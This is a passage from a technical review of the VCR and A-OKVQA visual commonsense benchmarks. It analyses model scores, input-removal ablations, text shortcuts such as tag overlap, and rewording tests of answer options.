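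In other respects the comparison favours models. A fine-tuned model can train on questions by the same pool of writers and learn which answer they tend to prefer when a question is ambiguous. The workers who produced the human score presumably had no such practice. Zellers and colleagues also adjusted the distractors until people got about 90% right, so the human score depends partly on that design choice. Parity on VCR therefore means that the model and human totals are too close to tell apart. A model could reach 85% by getting ambiguous questions right and missing some that almost everyone finds easy.

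### A-OKVQA's first scores

Schwenk and colleagues didn't report a human score for A-OKVQA. In multiple choice, their best fine-tuned model, GPV-2, scored 60.3% on the validation questions and 53.7% on the test questions. All five specialised models they fine-tuned on A-OKVQA did much worse on the test set than on the validation set. The table compares them with three models that had lower validation scores or less training.

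| Model | Validation | Test | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 49.0% | 40.1% | −8.9 |
| ViLBERT | 49.1% | 41.5% | −7.6 |
| LXMERT | 51.4% | 41.6% | −9.8 |
| KRISP | 51.9% | 42.2% | −9.7 |
| GPV-2 | 60.3% | 53.7% | −6.6 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 48.2% | 45.7% | −2.5 |
| BERT, text only | 32.9% | 33.5% | +0.6 |
| GPT-3, text only | 35.1% | 35.2% | +0.1 |

(LXMERT is another vision-language transformer, and KRISP also draws on databases of facts.)

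With only 1,145 questions in the validation set, the sampling error on these differences is about three points, so the drops are too large to be due to chance. Schwenk and colleagues don't explain the drops.

LXMERT scored 9.8 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, and the difference in answer overlap with the training set is too small to explain all of it. The training set contains the answers to 87.6% of validation questions and 82.7% of test questions. Suppose that LXMERT could only get a question right if the answer appeared in training. Its validation score of 51.4% would then mean that it got 58.7% of such questions right. At the same rate, it would score 48.5% on the test set, a drop of 2.9 points.

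The test photographs might also be harder. For training and validation, Schwenk and colleagues used COCO's object labels to find photographs with more than three objects. The test photographs have no public labels, so they trained a program to recognise such images, and it was right 78% of the time on the validation set. Harder photographs would fit with the fact that the text-only models' scores did not drop, although those scores are so close to chance that they could not fall much. But CLIP, which had no A-OKVQA training, lost only 2.5 points, so harder photographs probably explain only part of the gap.

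Some models may instead have had an advantage on the validation set. According to the supplement by Schwenk and colleagues, LXMERT's earlier training included captions and questions written for COCO photographs. If these covered photographs in A-OKVQA's validation set, LXMERT would have had practice on them but not on the test photographs, whose captions are not public. This doesn't explain the 7.6-point drop for ViLBERT, which learned from captioned web images instead. The cause remains unclear, and a validation score on A-OKVQA shouldn't stand in for a test score.

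### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent A-OKVQA scores seem to come from the validation set. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced that it would archive its leaderboard site in mid-May 2025 and stop accepting submissions. If that site scored A-OKVQA test submissions, new models no longer have an official way to get a test score.

The clearest recent results come from Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*. They used a benchmark's test questions only if the answers are public, so their A-OKVQA scores come from the validation set. A second model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each reply was correct. In *ViFP*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial models but don't say which set produced the scores. They asked each model for an answer, a reason and its confidence in every option. Their method, ViFP, then sorts the questions into 11 types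 and has the model answer a few smaller questions first, such as which objects matter and what they look like.

| Model | Tested by | Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Huang and colleagues | no examples | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Huang and colleagues | no examples | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Huang and colleagues | no examples, direct reply | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Huang and colleagues | no examples, step-by-step reasoning | 91.3% |
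| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | answer with reason | 88.8% |
| Grok-4 | Zhang and colleagues | answer with reason | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | answer with reason | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | ViFP | 92.0% |

Even allowing for different question sets and prompts, these models are far ahead of GPV-2. Corrected for chance, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 0.89, compared with 0.47 for GPV-2 on the same validation questions. Its uncorrected accuracy is 91.4%, so it gets about 98 of the 1,145 questions wrong. Some of those questions may have faulty answer keys, and without a human score it's hard to know how much room for improvement remains.

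The gap between validation and test scores may have narrowed too. Wizwand's *Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering on A-OKVQA 1.0 (test)*, which collects published results, lists the model Prophet++ at 86.7%. Zhang and colleagues list it at 87.7%, probably its validation score.

The order of the models in the table is much less certain than the overall rise. Grok-4 scored seven points below a Qwen model with only three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), probably because of differences in prompts, scoring or training data more than in common sense. GPT-4o's results vary even more. *Coherent Multimodal Reasoning with Iterative Self-Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 72.1% for it on A-OKVQA, almost 17 points below the figure from Zhang and colleagues. With samples of 1,000 questions or more, chance would account for only two or three points of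 that gap. The two evaluations must have used different questions, answer formats or ways of reading the model's replies.

Recent VCR scores are harder still to interpret. The same paper gives GPT-4o a single accuracy figure of 78.5% on VCR. *MMCOMET* reports 65.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, 72.1% for the 32-billion version and 73.8% for InternVL3-38B. These are the best results from several zero-shot and few-shot set-ups. *MMCOMET* also changed the task so that models chose a rationale without being given the correct answer. This is harder than QA→R, and no score on the leaderboard measures the same thing.

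Joshi, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Can Argus Judge Them All?*, kept the two standard rounds and gave models no VCR training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 79.5% on Q→A and 75.8% on QA→R, and Gemma-3-4B scored 77.2% and 73.9%. The paper gives no joint score, which for the Qwen model could be anywhere from 55.3% to 75.8%. There are two reasons to doubt the figures. Joshi and colleagues say they used the test set, but the leaderboard has no matching entries. They also report 70.2% on Q→A for LXMERT without VCR training, five points more than R2C scored after training on the benchmark.

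### How much did general pre-training help?

Models like UNITER and VILLA learned from captioned images before they trained on VCR. This earlier stage, called pre-training, might explain the rise in scores. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing models with and without it.

| Model | Task | Without pre-training | With pre-training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLA | NLVR2 | 51.2% | 79.3% | 28.1 |
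| VILLA | VQA | 68.4% | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| VILLA | VCR, Q→AR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 1.8 |
| UNITER | VCR, Q→AR | 52.2% | 54.4% | 2.2 |
| ViLBERT | VCR, Q→AR | 49.5% | 54.0% | 4.5 |

In NLVR2, a model has to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, so guessing scores 50%. VILLA learned almost nothing about this task without pre-training, but on VCR it did nearly as well without pre-training as with it. Li and colleagues also found that the pre-trained models started ahead on VCR, but their lead shrank as training went on.

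They suggest two reasons. Pre-training mostly teaches a model to fill in hidden words or image regions and to tell whether a caption fits a picture, which is closer to matching than to inference. VCR's film stills also look different from the captioned photographs the models learned from.

VCR's size may be a third reason, since a model can learn much of what it needs for the benchmark from more than 200,000 questions. The contrast with NLVR2 also exaggerates the problem, because any improvement looks large when a model would otherwise score near chance. The 5.2-point gain on VQA is a fairer comparison, and it is still larger than VILLA's gain on VCR.

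If a model gets most of its score from training on VCR's own questions, the score is a weaker measure of general common sense, because a person's common sense doesn't depend on having answered thousands of similar questions about films. This concern applies to the fine-tuned models from 2019 and 2020, but GPT-4 had only four examples, so nearly all of its 56.2% must have come from its general training, whether or not it saw the images.

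### Which models trained on the benchmarks?

Training on the benchmark is well documented for the older models. R2C, UNITER, VILLA and ViLBERT were all trained on VCR's questions, and the five specialised models that Schwenk and colleagues tested were trained on A-OKVQA's.

It's often unclear whether a general model's zero-shot score is really zero-shot. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues say whether the models they tested had trained on A-OKVQA. If the small Qwen model had and Grok-4 had not, that could explain why the Qwen model surprisingly scored higher, but so could differences in prompts and scoring.

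ViFP's 92.0% is a borderline case because Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to A-OKVQA without retraining Gemini. They developed the question types and the smaller questions using GPT-4o and 2,000 of the benchmark's training questions.

Results from Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the models already knew A-OKVQA. They gave models up to eight solved examples from its training set, which should help a model that is new to the benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's best score with examples was 91.2%, slightly lower than without them, and the 3-billion-parameter version's score fell from 85.4% to 82.0%. However, examples also did little on most of the other question sets in the study, and Huang and colleagues conclude that such models are generally bad at learning from examples.

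*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of training a model on A-OKVQA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its outputs. The model's score on 500 validation questions rose from 46.8% to 51.6% after this training. Another version of the model, which had trained only on computer-generated scenes and broke each question into smaller ones, scored 49.4% on the same questions. Part of the gain from training on a benchmark may therefore come from general practice at answering questions. The evidence is weak, because with only 500 questions each score has a margin of error of more than four points.

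Even complete training records would not show how a model reaches its answers. In A-OKVQA's direct-answer format, ViLBERT scored 25.9% on the test set, as did ClipCap, a captioning model that Schwenk and colleagues adapted to answer questions. Yet ClipCap failed on 44% of the questions that ViLBERT got right, and ViLBERT failed on 49% of those that ClipCap got right. The models had different abilities despite their equal scores, and the score doesn't show whether either of them combined the photograph with common sense.

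## What happens when the image or the question is removed

If answering requires both the image and the question, a model without one of them should do no better than guessing. Researchers check this with a text-only test, which removes the image, and an image-only test, which removes the question and leaves the image and the four answer options. Any accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing must come from the remaining inputs.

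The results are easiest to compare as the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

(accuracy without the input − chance) / (accuracy with everything − chance)

With chance at 25%, a model that scores 75% with the image and 50% without it keeps half of its above-chance accuracy, or 25 of 50 points. Dividing the raw scores would give two thirds instead, and would give one third even if the model only guessed without the image.

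### Withholding an input, or training without it

Researchers can remove an input only at test time or from training onward, and the choice affects what the score means. Withholding the image at test time from a model trained with images shows how much that model relies on it. Researchers can also train a model on the text alone to see how well it can learn to answer without the image. Training without the image usually yields the higher score.

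Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions from four visual benchmarks, without the pictures or videos. The four did not include VCR or A-OKVQA. They then split each test set into parts, trained the model on the text of all but one part, and tested it on the remaining part. They repeated this until they had tested it on every question.

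| Benchmark | Text only, no training | Text only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% |

The questions in CV-Bench and VSI-Bench come from templates, so they have regular patterns that a model can learn. The gains were much smaller on the other two benchmarks, whose questions were written by people and language models. VCR's questions are also hand-written, but it has far more of them for a model to train on.

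The same study shows why a higher score after training can mislead. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made the same way as those in VSI-Bench. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the gain didn't depend on the videos.

Another method is to replace the image with one from a different question. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) prefer this to using a blank image, which is unlike anything a model normally receives and can make it behave unpredictably. The replacement image looks normal but carries no information about the answer. However, it may happen to fit one of the wrong options and so may lead the model to choose it.

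### VCR without the image

Zellers and colleagues trained a BERT model on VCR's text alone, and it scored 53.8% on answers and 64.1% on rationales. R2C, which also had the images, scored 63.8% and 67.2%. BERT's above-chance accuracy was 74% of R2C's on answers and 93% on rationales. Because the two models differ, these percentages only roughly indicate how much the images contributed.

Language ability mattered a great deal at the time. Zellers and colleagues also trained four older question-answering models that did use the images. These scored between 39.4% and 45.5% on answers and between 25.1% and 36.1% on rationales, all worse than BERT without the images. The researchers suggest that VCR's complex language may have been one of the difficulties.

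Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models with and without some of their inputs. They used UNITER, VILLA and VL-BERT, another vision-language transformer of that generation. For QA→R, "no question" in the table means that both the question and the correct answer were removed, because the model normally gets both before it chooses a rationale.

| Model and score | All inputs | No image | Share kept | No question | Share kept |
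|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, Q→A | 74.4% | 59.6% | 70% | 59.3% | 69% |
| UNITER, QA→R | 76.9% | 68.6% | 84% | 57.2% | 62% |
| UNITER, Q→AR | 57.5% | 41.0% | 68% | 34.5% | 55% |
| VL-BERT, Q→A | 72.6% | 58.8% | 71% | 56.4% | 66% |
| VL-BERT, QA→R | 74.0% | 66.0% | 84% | 53.5% | 58% |
| VL-BERT, Q→AR | 54.0% | 38.9% | 68% | 30.8% | 51% |
| VILLA, Q→A | 75.4% | 60.5% | 70% | 60.6% | 71% |
| VILLA, QA→R | 78.7% | 71.0% | 86% | 58.8% | 63% |
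| VILLA, Q→AR | 59.5% | 43.1% | 69% | 36.2% | 56% |

Without the image, UNITER keeps 70% of its above-chance accuracy on answers: (59.6 − 25) / (74.4 − 25) = 34.6 / 49.4. On rationales it keeps 84% (43.6 / 51.9). The other two models keep almost the same shares, so the result isn't specific to UNITER's design.

Choosing a rationale depends least on the image. Without the image, VILLA chose the right rationale 71.0% of the time, more often than R2C did with it. Li and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts in the text, such as repeated tags. The longer text may also give the model more to reason from, since the input includes the correct answer and the model only has to find a rationale that supports it.

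Li and colleagues call the cut-down models "variants" and don't say plainly whether they trained them without the missing input or only withheld it at test time. The scores are weak evidence that they trained them without it. UNITER without the image beat the BERT model that Zellers and colleagues had trained on text by 5.8 points on answers and 4.5 on rationales, and a model trained with images would probably do worse than that if they were withheld only at test time. But UNITER may just be better at language, so the scores don't settle the question. It therefore remains unclear how far the figures describe VCR rather than these three models.

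Text-only scores are a lower bound on how many questions can be answered without the image, and they have risen as language models have improved. The weakest text-only model that Zellers and colleagues tested scored 28.1% on answers, the next scored 45.8%, and BERT scored 53.8%. VILLA scored 60.5% without the image. Even 60.5% may be too low a bound, because a rule that counts the words an answer shares with the question scored 66.29%.

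Li and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the model's representation of another part. In UNITER and VILLA, the element used to select an option attended mostly to the words of the answers and rationales and much less to the objects in the picture. Words attended almost entirely to other words, especially in the rationale task. This fits the small drops on rationales, but it is weaker evidence than the drops themselves, because a little attention to the relevant hand or face may be enough to answer a question.

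Text-only VCR results for today's general models are hard to find. GPT-4 has a leaderboard entry, but it is unclear whether the model saw the stills, so the entry may not be a text-only result.

### VCR without the question

Without the question, the three models still chose the right answer 56% to 61% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from the options rather than the image. RoBERTa, trained on the options alone, scored 51.84% on answers and 58.39% on rationales. UNITER, which also had the image, scored 59.3% and 57.2%. So the image may have added several points on answers, but there is no sign that it helped on rationales.

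UNITER keeps about 70% of its above-chance accuracy in choosing answers when the image is removed, and about 70% when the question is removed instead. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many items must be answerable with either one missing.

Two simplifying assumptions give an upper limit on how many questions need both inputs. Suppose that UNITER either determines the correct answer or guesses at random, and that adding an input never stops it from determining an answer. Its scores then imply that it determines 66% of the answers with both inputs, 46% without the image, and 46% without the question. At most 20% of the questions (66 − 46) therefore need both. The share could be as low as zero, because the answers it determines without the image and those it determines without the question may differ enough to make up the full 66% together.

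Some of VCR's answer questions probably do require cross-modal inference. UNITER scored 74.99% on the 2,700 or so validation questions that all three of Wang and colleagues' partial-input models got wrong. Corrected for guessing, that score suggests it could answer about two thirds of them, or roughly 7% of the validation set. The real share could be higher, since Wang and colleagues also filtered for other things, or lower, if their partial-input models were weaker than those of Li and colleagues. So for a model like UNITER, something like 7% to 20% of the answer questions may require cross-modal inference. Some of these will be activity questions that need very little common sense.

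### Why CLIP did better on A-OKVQA without the question

Schwenk and colleagues found that models did poorly on A-OKVQA when given only the question but fairly well when given only the photograph. The table gives multiple-choice scores. "Trained" means that the researchers trained the model, or a small network on top of it, on A-OKVQA.

| Input besides the options | Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
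| None | Most common training answer | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Question | CLIP, zero-shot | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Question | BERT, trained | 32.9% | 33.5% |
| Question | GPT-3, ten examples | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| Question | CLIP, trained to match | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| Image | CLIP, zero-shot | 56.3% | 53.9% |
| Image | CLIP, trained to match | 52.6% | 50.1% |
| Image and question | CLIP, zero-shot | 48.2% | 45.7% |
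| Image and question | CLIP, trained to match | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Image and question | GPV-2, trained | 60.3% | 53.7% |

CLIP was not trained on A-OKVQA and was not given the question, but it matched the test-set score of GPV-2, the best fine-tuned model in the study. Its score fell by about eight points when the question was added.

Both results follow from how CLIP chooses an answer. It represents the photograph and each option as lists of numbers and picks the option closest to the photograph. For "What animals are these?", it picks "horse" because the photograph looks like others that people caption with that word, so the question adds nothing in this case.

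Schwenk and colleagues included the question by adding the numbers that represent it to those that represent the photograph, then comparing the sum with each option. In effect, each option's score combines how well it matches the photograph with how well it matches the question. But an option can match the question because the two are about similar things, without being a good answer.

In an example with invented scores, CLIP has to choose what a man standing by some bags is waiting for. The photograph matches "cab" at 0.25 and "delivery" at 0.22, so CLIP correctly picks the cab from the photograph alone. The question might match "cab" at 0.74 and "delivery" at 0.80, because people often write about waiting for deliveries. Adding the two scores gives 0.99 for the cab and 1.02 for the delivery, so CLIP picks the delivery when it also uses the question. Matching options to the question alone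 scored only 30.4%, no better than always choosing the most common answer, so including the question's score mostly adds noise to a fairly good signal from the photograph.

This drop therefore reflects a crude way of combining inputs more than it reflects the benchmark. The trained version of CLIP could learn to combine them, but including the question then helped by only about one point. That small gain does count against the benchmark, although a small network on top of CLIP is still poor at interpreting questions.

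CLIP's success depends on the options. Schwenk and colleagues also trained a classifier on CLIP's image features. It first chose an answer from a long list, ignoring the options, and then took the option nearest to that answer. It scored 33.2% on the validation set, compared with 56.3% for matching the options directly. In the direct-answer format, which has no options, zero-shot CLIP scored 2.2% from the photograph alone.

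The classifiers' results make more sense in the direct-answer format. They scored 5.2% with only the photograph, 13.1% with only the question and 19.0% with both.

So the photograph often helps to eliminate the three wrong options without suggesting the answer by itself. One would expect this if many of the wrong options name things that aren't in the photograph. Elimination of this kind doesn't work on every benchmark. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them similar to CLIP, on 192 questions from four benchmarks, several of which depend on small details or on where things are. With the benchmarks' original options, these models' accuracy fell to chance.

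Matching an image to an answer can also involve more than recognising what is in the picture. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and a caption for a photograph of a man with suitcases at a kerb may well mention a taxi that isn't in view. Picking "cab" on that basis uses something like everyday knowledge, but it can't be an inference from the photograph and the question together, because CLIP wasn't given the question.

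### Current models on A-OKVQA

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on A-OKVQA with and without the photographs, and did not retrain the models.

| Model | With photograph | Without | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90% | 51% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89% | 47% | 34% |
| InternVL3-8B | 88% | 48% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86% | 47% | 36% |
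| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 46% | 36% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 82% | 47% | 39% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77% | 38% | 25% |

Without the image, six of the seven models in Lan and colleagues' comparison still score more than 20 points above chance on A-OKVQA, where chance is 25%. On the other two benchmarks, which have yes-or-no questions, the models score around 50%. Lan and colleagues' statement that all the models drop to near chance is therefore true only of those two benchmarks.

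These models also score much higher from text alone than the models of 2022, the best of which scored 38.6%. Part of the rise is probably due to method. GPT-3, for instance, wrote its answers without seeing the options, whereas a model that is given "riding, breathing, walking, magic" can rule out magic. Newer language models also know more, and they may have been trained on A-OKVQA's public questions. Whatever the cause, models can now use shortcuts in A-OKVQA's text as well as in its photographs.

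Even so, today's models depend more on the image in A-OKVQA than older models did in VCR. Without the image, the older models kept about 70% of their above-chance accuracy in choosing answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the older models were trained on VCR and may have been trained without images.

Lan and colleagues also damaged the photographs instead of removing them. With three quarters of the photograph blacked out, Qwen3-VL-32B still scored 72%, keeping over 70% of its above-chance accuracy. With heavy random noise mixed in, it scored 73%. The researchers take this to show that the benchmark is insensitive to the loss of visual detail. The scores may also have stayed high because a small part of a photograph can be enough to identify the scene. A strip of sand and sea shows that the scene is a beach, and a person with common sense could infer a good deal from that.

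Another test blacked out the object that the question was about. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 90% to 80% with only the object's own pixels covered, and to 74% with a box around it covered. (These figures are labelled as shares of "yes" answers, which doesn't suit four-option questions, but the starting values match the accuracies above.) The box result is more informative, because covering only the pixels leaves a silhouette that can still show what the object is. The 74% is far above the 51% without any photograph, which suggests that models get much of the information they need from the surroundings.

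### Evidence from other benchmarks

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three general and three medical benchmarks, which did not include VCR or A-OKVQA. They asked the usual questions without the images or videos and didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the visuals included. In a separate test, such models confidently described images they had not been given.

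Those percentages are ratios of raw scores, so they include correct answers expected from guessing. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question in this study, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them (829 of 1,730 questions). It kept 63% of its raw accuracy but only 45% of its accuracy above chance. That is still high for a benchmark that was filtered to remove questions text-only models could solve.

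The prompt's wording also affected the results. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks compared. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing, though they acknowledge this is an inference. They also found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised scores significantly, which suggests that the models had seen questions from it in training. Both effects make it hard to compare text-only scores across studies.

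Some models rarely answer without an image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of such questions. Counting those replies as wrong would make a benchmark seem to depend on images more than it does. The paper also warns against counting the multiple-choice questions that at least one of several models gets right without the image. If five models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 76% of the time.

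As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image, but this can also delete questions that a model guessed correctly by chance. With three models, the method removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, while three random guessers would have removed 58%.

Madaan and colleagues tested whether models could answer without the right image or without the right question on 23 benchmarks, which again did not include VCR or A-OKVQA. They combined the votes of three models and gave them the right text with a wrong image, the right image with a wrong question, or, as a baseline, a wrong image and a wrong question. They kept the real answer options when they changed the question. Only four benchmarks held up in both tests. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the models scored 26 points above the baseline with the right text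 and a wrong image. On MMBench, a broad test of visual abilities, they scored 41 points above it with the right image and a wrong question.

Madaan and colleagues argue that benchmark designers who tried to stop models from answering from the text alone have often made questions that models can answer from the image alone. A-OKVQA fits this description, since its filtering was meant to remove questions that models could answer without the image, but not those they could answer without reading the question. Larger models didn't solve the problem on the benchmarks in the study, and on some they relied even more on a single input.

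Overall scores can also hide differences within a benchmark. Madaan and colleagues found that, for one set of questions about COCO photographs, the text alone was of little use overall, but using it alone scored 54% on questions about relative positions, against a baseline of 32%. VCR's explanation and activity questions could differ in the same way, and Li and colleagues' totals would not show it.

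A fuller design tests the same items with the image, the question, both, or neither. *MedQA-MM* (2026) did this for medical images with a panel of open models. The models averaged 62.6% with the image, question and options, 54.0% without the image, 43.8% without the question, and 29.7% with the options alone. Comparing the last two figures shows how much the image adds when there is no question, which the VCR results leave uncertain.

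### When a good guess is common sense

A model that guesses, without the photograph, that the seated man has trouble walking may be using the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test, so its success is not necessarily just a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues disagree, at least for benchmarks meant to test vision. They give the example of a question about the height of a refrigerator in a picture. Most refrigerators are 150 to 180 centimetres tall, so a model can answer well without measuring anything in the image. They count this knowledge as a shortcut, even though it is genuine, because it makes the image redundant.

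Their definition suits a test of visual measurement better than it suits VCR or A-OKVQA, which are meant to test everyday knowledge as well as sight. A correct guess about the man on the cart can still be evidence of common sense, though not evidence that the model combined common sense with the photograph. Much of the text-only accuracy on VCR may not involve common sense at all, since counting shared words works so well.

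Success without the image also doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. Suppose the question is why a man in the street is holding an open umbrella. A model can guess from the words alone that it is raining, but if it also has the picture, it may well use the wet pavement. Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images". UNITER's answers improved by 15 points with the still, and Qwen3-VL-32B's by 39 with the photograph.

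A large drop in accuracy without the image shows that a benchmark tests visual perception, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark also tests inference. For example, a model may have to guess the answer to "What animals are these?" without the photograph, but with it, the model only has to recognise a horse.

A more direct test of whether a model uses the image is to change the image so that the right answer changes. Lan and colleagues did this with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, using an image editor to replace the object in 117 photographs so that the answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. So they did use the image, but they often still inferred the object from the rest of the scene.

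Some benchmarks are designed to penalize models that ignore the image. VQAv2, a revision of an early set of questions about photographs, pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model that relies on the words alone must get at least one wrong. Neither VCR nor A-OKVQA has such pairs. To pair the diner question this way, VCR would need a second still in which the man is pointing because he has just told a joke.

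## What happens when the options are reworded

Removing the image or the question takes away information a model may need to answer correctly. Rewording the options is a milder test, because the picture, the question and the right answer stay the same. If a model has inferred that [person2] is going into a store, its choice shouldn't depend on whether the option uses "[person2]" or "he".

The wording of the options matters on VCR. In the question about what [person1] thinks of [person2]'s dress, the right option repeats both object tags and the word "dress" from the question. One distractor also repeats both tags, another repeats one of them, and the third repeats nothing.

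Ye and Kovashka found that the right option shares the most tags with the question in 67.8% of answer questions and 65.2% of rationale questions. R2C's design may make this overlap easier to exploit, because it attaches features of the image region to each tag. The same features then appear in the question and the right option, and the model can match those too.

In their 2023 study of dataset bias, Wang and colleagues exploited this pattern by always picking the option that shared the most references to people with the question. This rule scored 66.15% on answers and 63.04% on rationales. For their best simple rules, they report a joint score of 43.74%, compared with 44.0% for R2C on the test questions. The 43.74% is exactly the product of those rules' separate scores on answers and rationales, so they may have multiplied the two instead of counting the questions where both choices were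 correct. Even if the two sets of correct choices overlapped as little as possible, the joint score would still be about 32%.

The survey by Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj nevertheless describes shortcut use on VCR as "extremely unlikely", since guessing earns only 6.25% on the joint score. Joint scoring protects against lucky guesses, but a model can still score well by using a shortcut that works in both rounds.

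### Swapping tags and pronouns

To measure how much models depend on the tags, Ye and Kovashka edited the answer options in the validation questions by rule. In the right option, they replaced tags with pronouns, choosing the gender from hints such as "his" or "her" and using "they" for groups. In the distractors, they replaced pronouns and other people's tags with the tag in the question, such as [person2] in "Where is [person2] going?"

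| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | [person2] is going into the store. | He is going into the store. |
| Distractor | [person2] is getting into a carriage. | No change |
| Distractor | [person1] is going to the bathroom. | [person2] is going to the bathroom. |
| Distractor | [person1] is going outside to play after a conversation with [person2]. | No change |

R2C chose the store before the edit and the bathroom after it. According to Ye and Kovashka, R2C could originally rule out the bathroom because that option was about [person1], which left little to rule out except the carriage. Ruling out an option about the wrong person is sensible, but it doesn't require the image or common sense.

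They ran the test on R2C and three models from 2019. B2T2 is BERT with image features added to its input, HGL connects words and image regions in a graph, and TAB-VCR adds objects and their attributes to R2C's tag matching. The edit applied to 16,154 questions about one person and 3,657 about a group, together three quarters of the validation set.

| Question about | Model | Answers: before | After | Rationales: before | After |
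|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | R2C | 64.5% | 58.5% | 67.8% | 62.0% |
| One person | HGL | 69.8% | 66.1% | 70.8% | 64.5% |
| One person | TAB-VCR | 70.5% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 66.3% |
| One person | B2T2 | 69.9% | 63.3% | 69.1% | 64.9% |
| A group | R2C | 62.2% | 59.7% | 66.9% | 65.4% |
| A group | HGL | 69.2% | 67.5% | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| A group | TAB-VCR | 69.8% | 66.8% | 71.3% | 70.9% |
| A group | B2T2 | 67.6% | 65.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |

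On questions about one person, the models lost about 5 points on answers and 6 on rationales on average. On questions about groups, they lost about 2 points on answers and 1 on rationales. Ye and Kovashka suspect that workers found it tedious to list every member of a group and wrote "they" instead. Right and wrong options would then refer to groups in much the same way, so rewording would remove less of a clue.

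After the 5-point loss, the four models still had about 88% of their above-chance accuracy on the single-person questions. The edit reverses the clue rather than just removing it, because the distractors now contain the question's tag and the right option doesn't. A model that relied only on matching tags would therefore do worse than guessing, so these models must have been using something else as well.

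That something else may not be the image, because words like "dress" remain after the edit. The best simple rule that Wang and colleagues tried still scored 49.75% on the edited questions.

The edit itself can also turn a wrong option into a defensible one. Ye and Kovashka assume that it makes no difference who a distractor is about, because distractors have nothing to do with the image. In another of their examples, the question is how [person2] is feeling, and the distractor "[person1] is very excited" becomes "[person2] is very excited". If [person2] looks excited, the question now has two defensible answers. This probably doesn't happen often, but it could account for some of the loss. Testing people on the edited questions would show how much.

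### Blanking out a single word

The second edit is adversarial, designed by Ye and Kovashka to make models fail. They trained a B2T2 model on ordinary VCR questions and had it score each option repeatedly, with a different word replaced by a blank each time. They then kept one blank per option, choosing the one that most lowered the right option's score or most raised a distractor's score.

They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the three or five words that had mattered most in each option and blanking out the rest.

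| Model | Task | Full options | One word blanked | Three words kept | Five words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | Answers | 63.8% | 49.8% | 65.9% | 67.5% |
| HGL | Answers | 69.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| TAB-VCR | Answers | 69.9% | 54.9% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| B2T2 | Answers | 68.5% | 37.0% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| R2C | Rationales | 67.2% | 47.0% | 44.5% | 55.3% |
| HGL | Rationales | 70.6% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 60.2% |
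| TAB-VCR | Rationales | 72.2% | 53.9% | 44.5% | 55.7% |
| B2T2 | Rationales | 68.5% | 34.7% | 37.6% | 54.5% |

Blanking one word per option lowered scores by 14 to 34 points. B2T2 lost the most, as expected, since another copy of B2T2 chose which words to blank. The other three models lost 14 to 15 points on answers and 18 to 20 on rationales. Those losses are still large for removing one word, given that answers average about seven and a half words and rationales about sixteen.

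Ye and Kovashka argue that most of the blanked words carry little meaning, so models must be relying on trivial hints. A quarter of the blanks were person tags, and the next most common were the full stop, "he", "is" and "they". But the twenty most common choices made up only 45% of the blanks.

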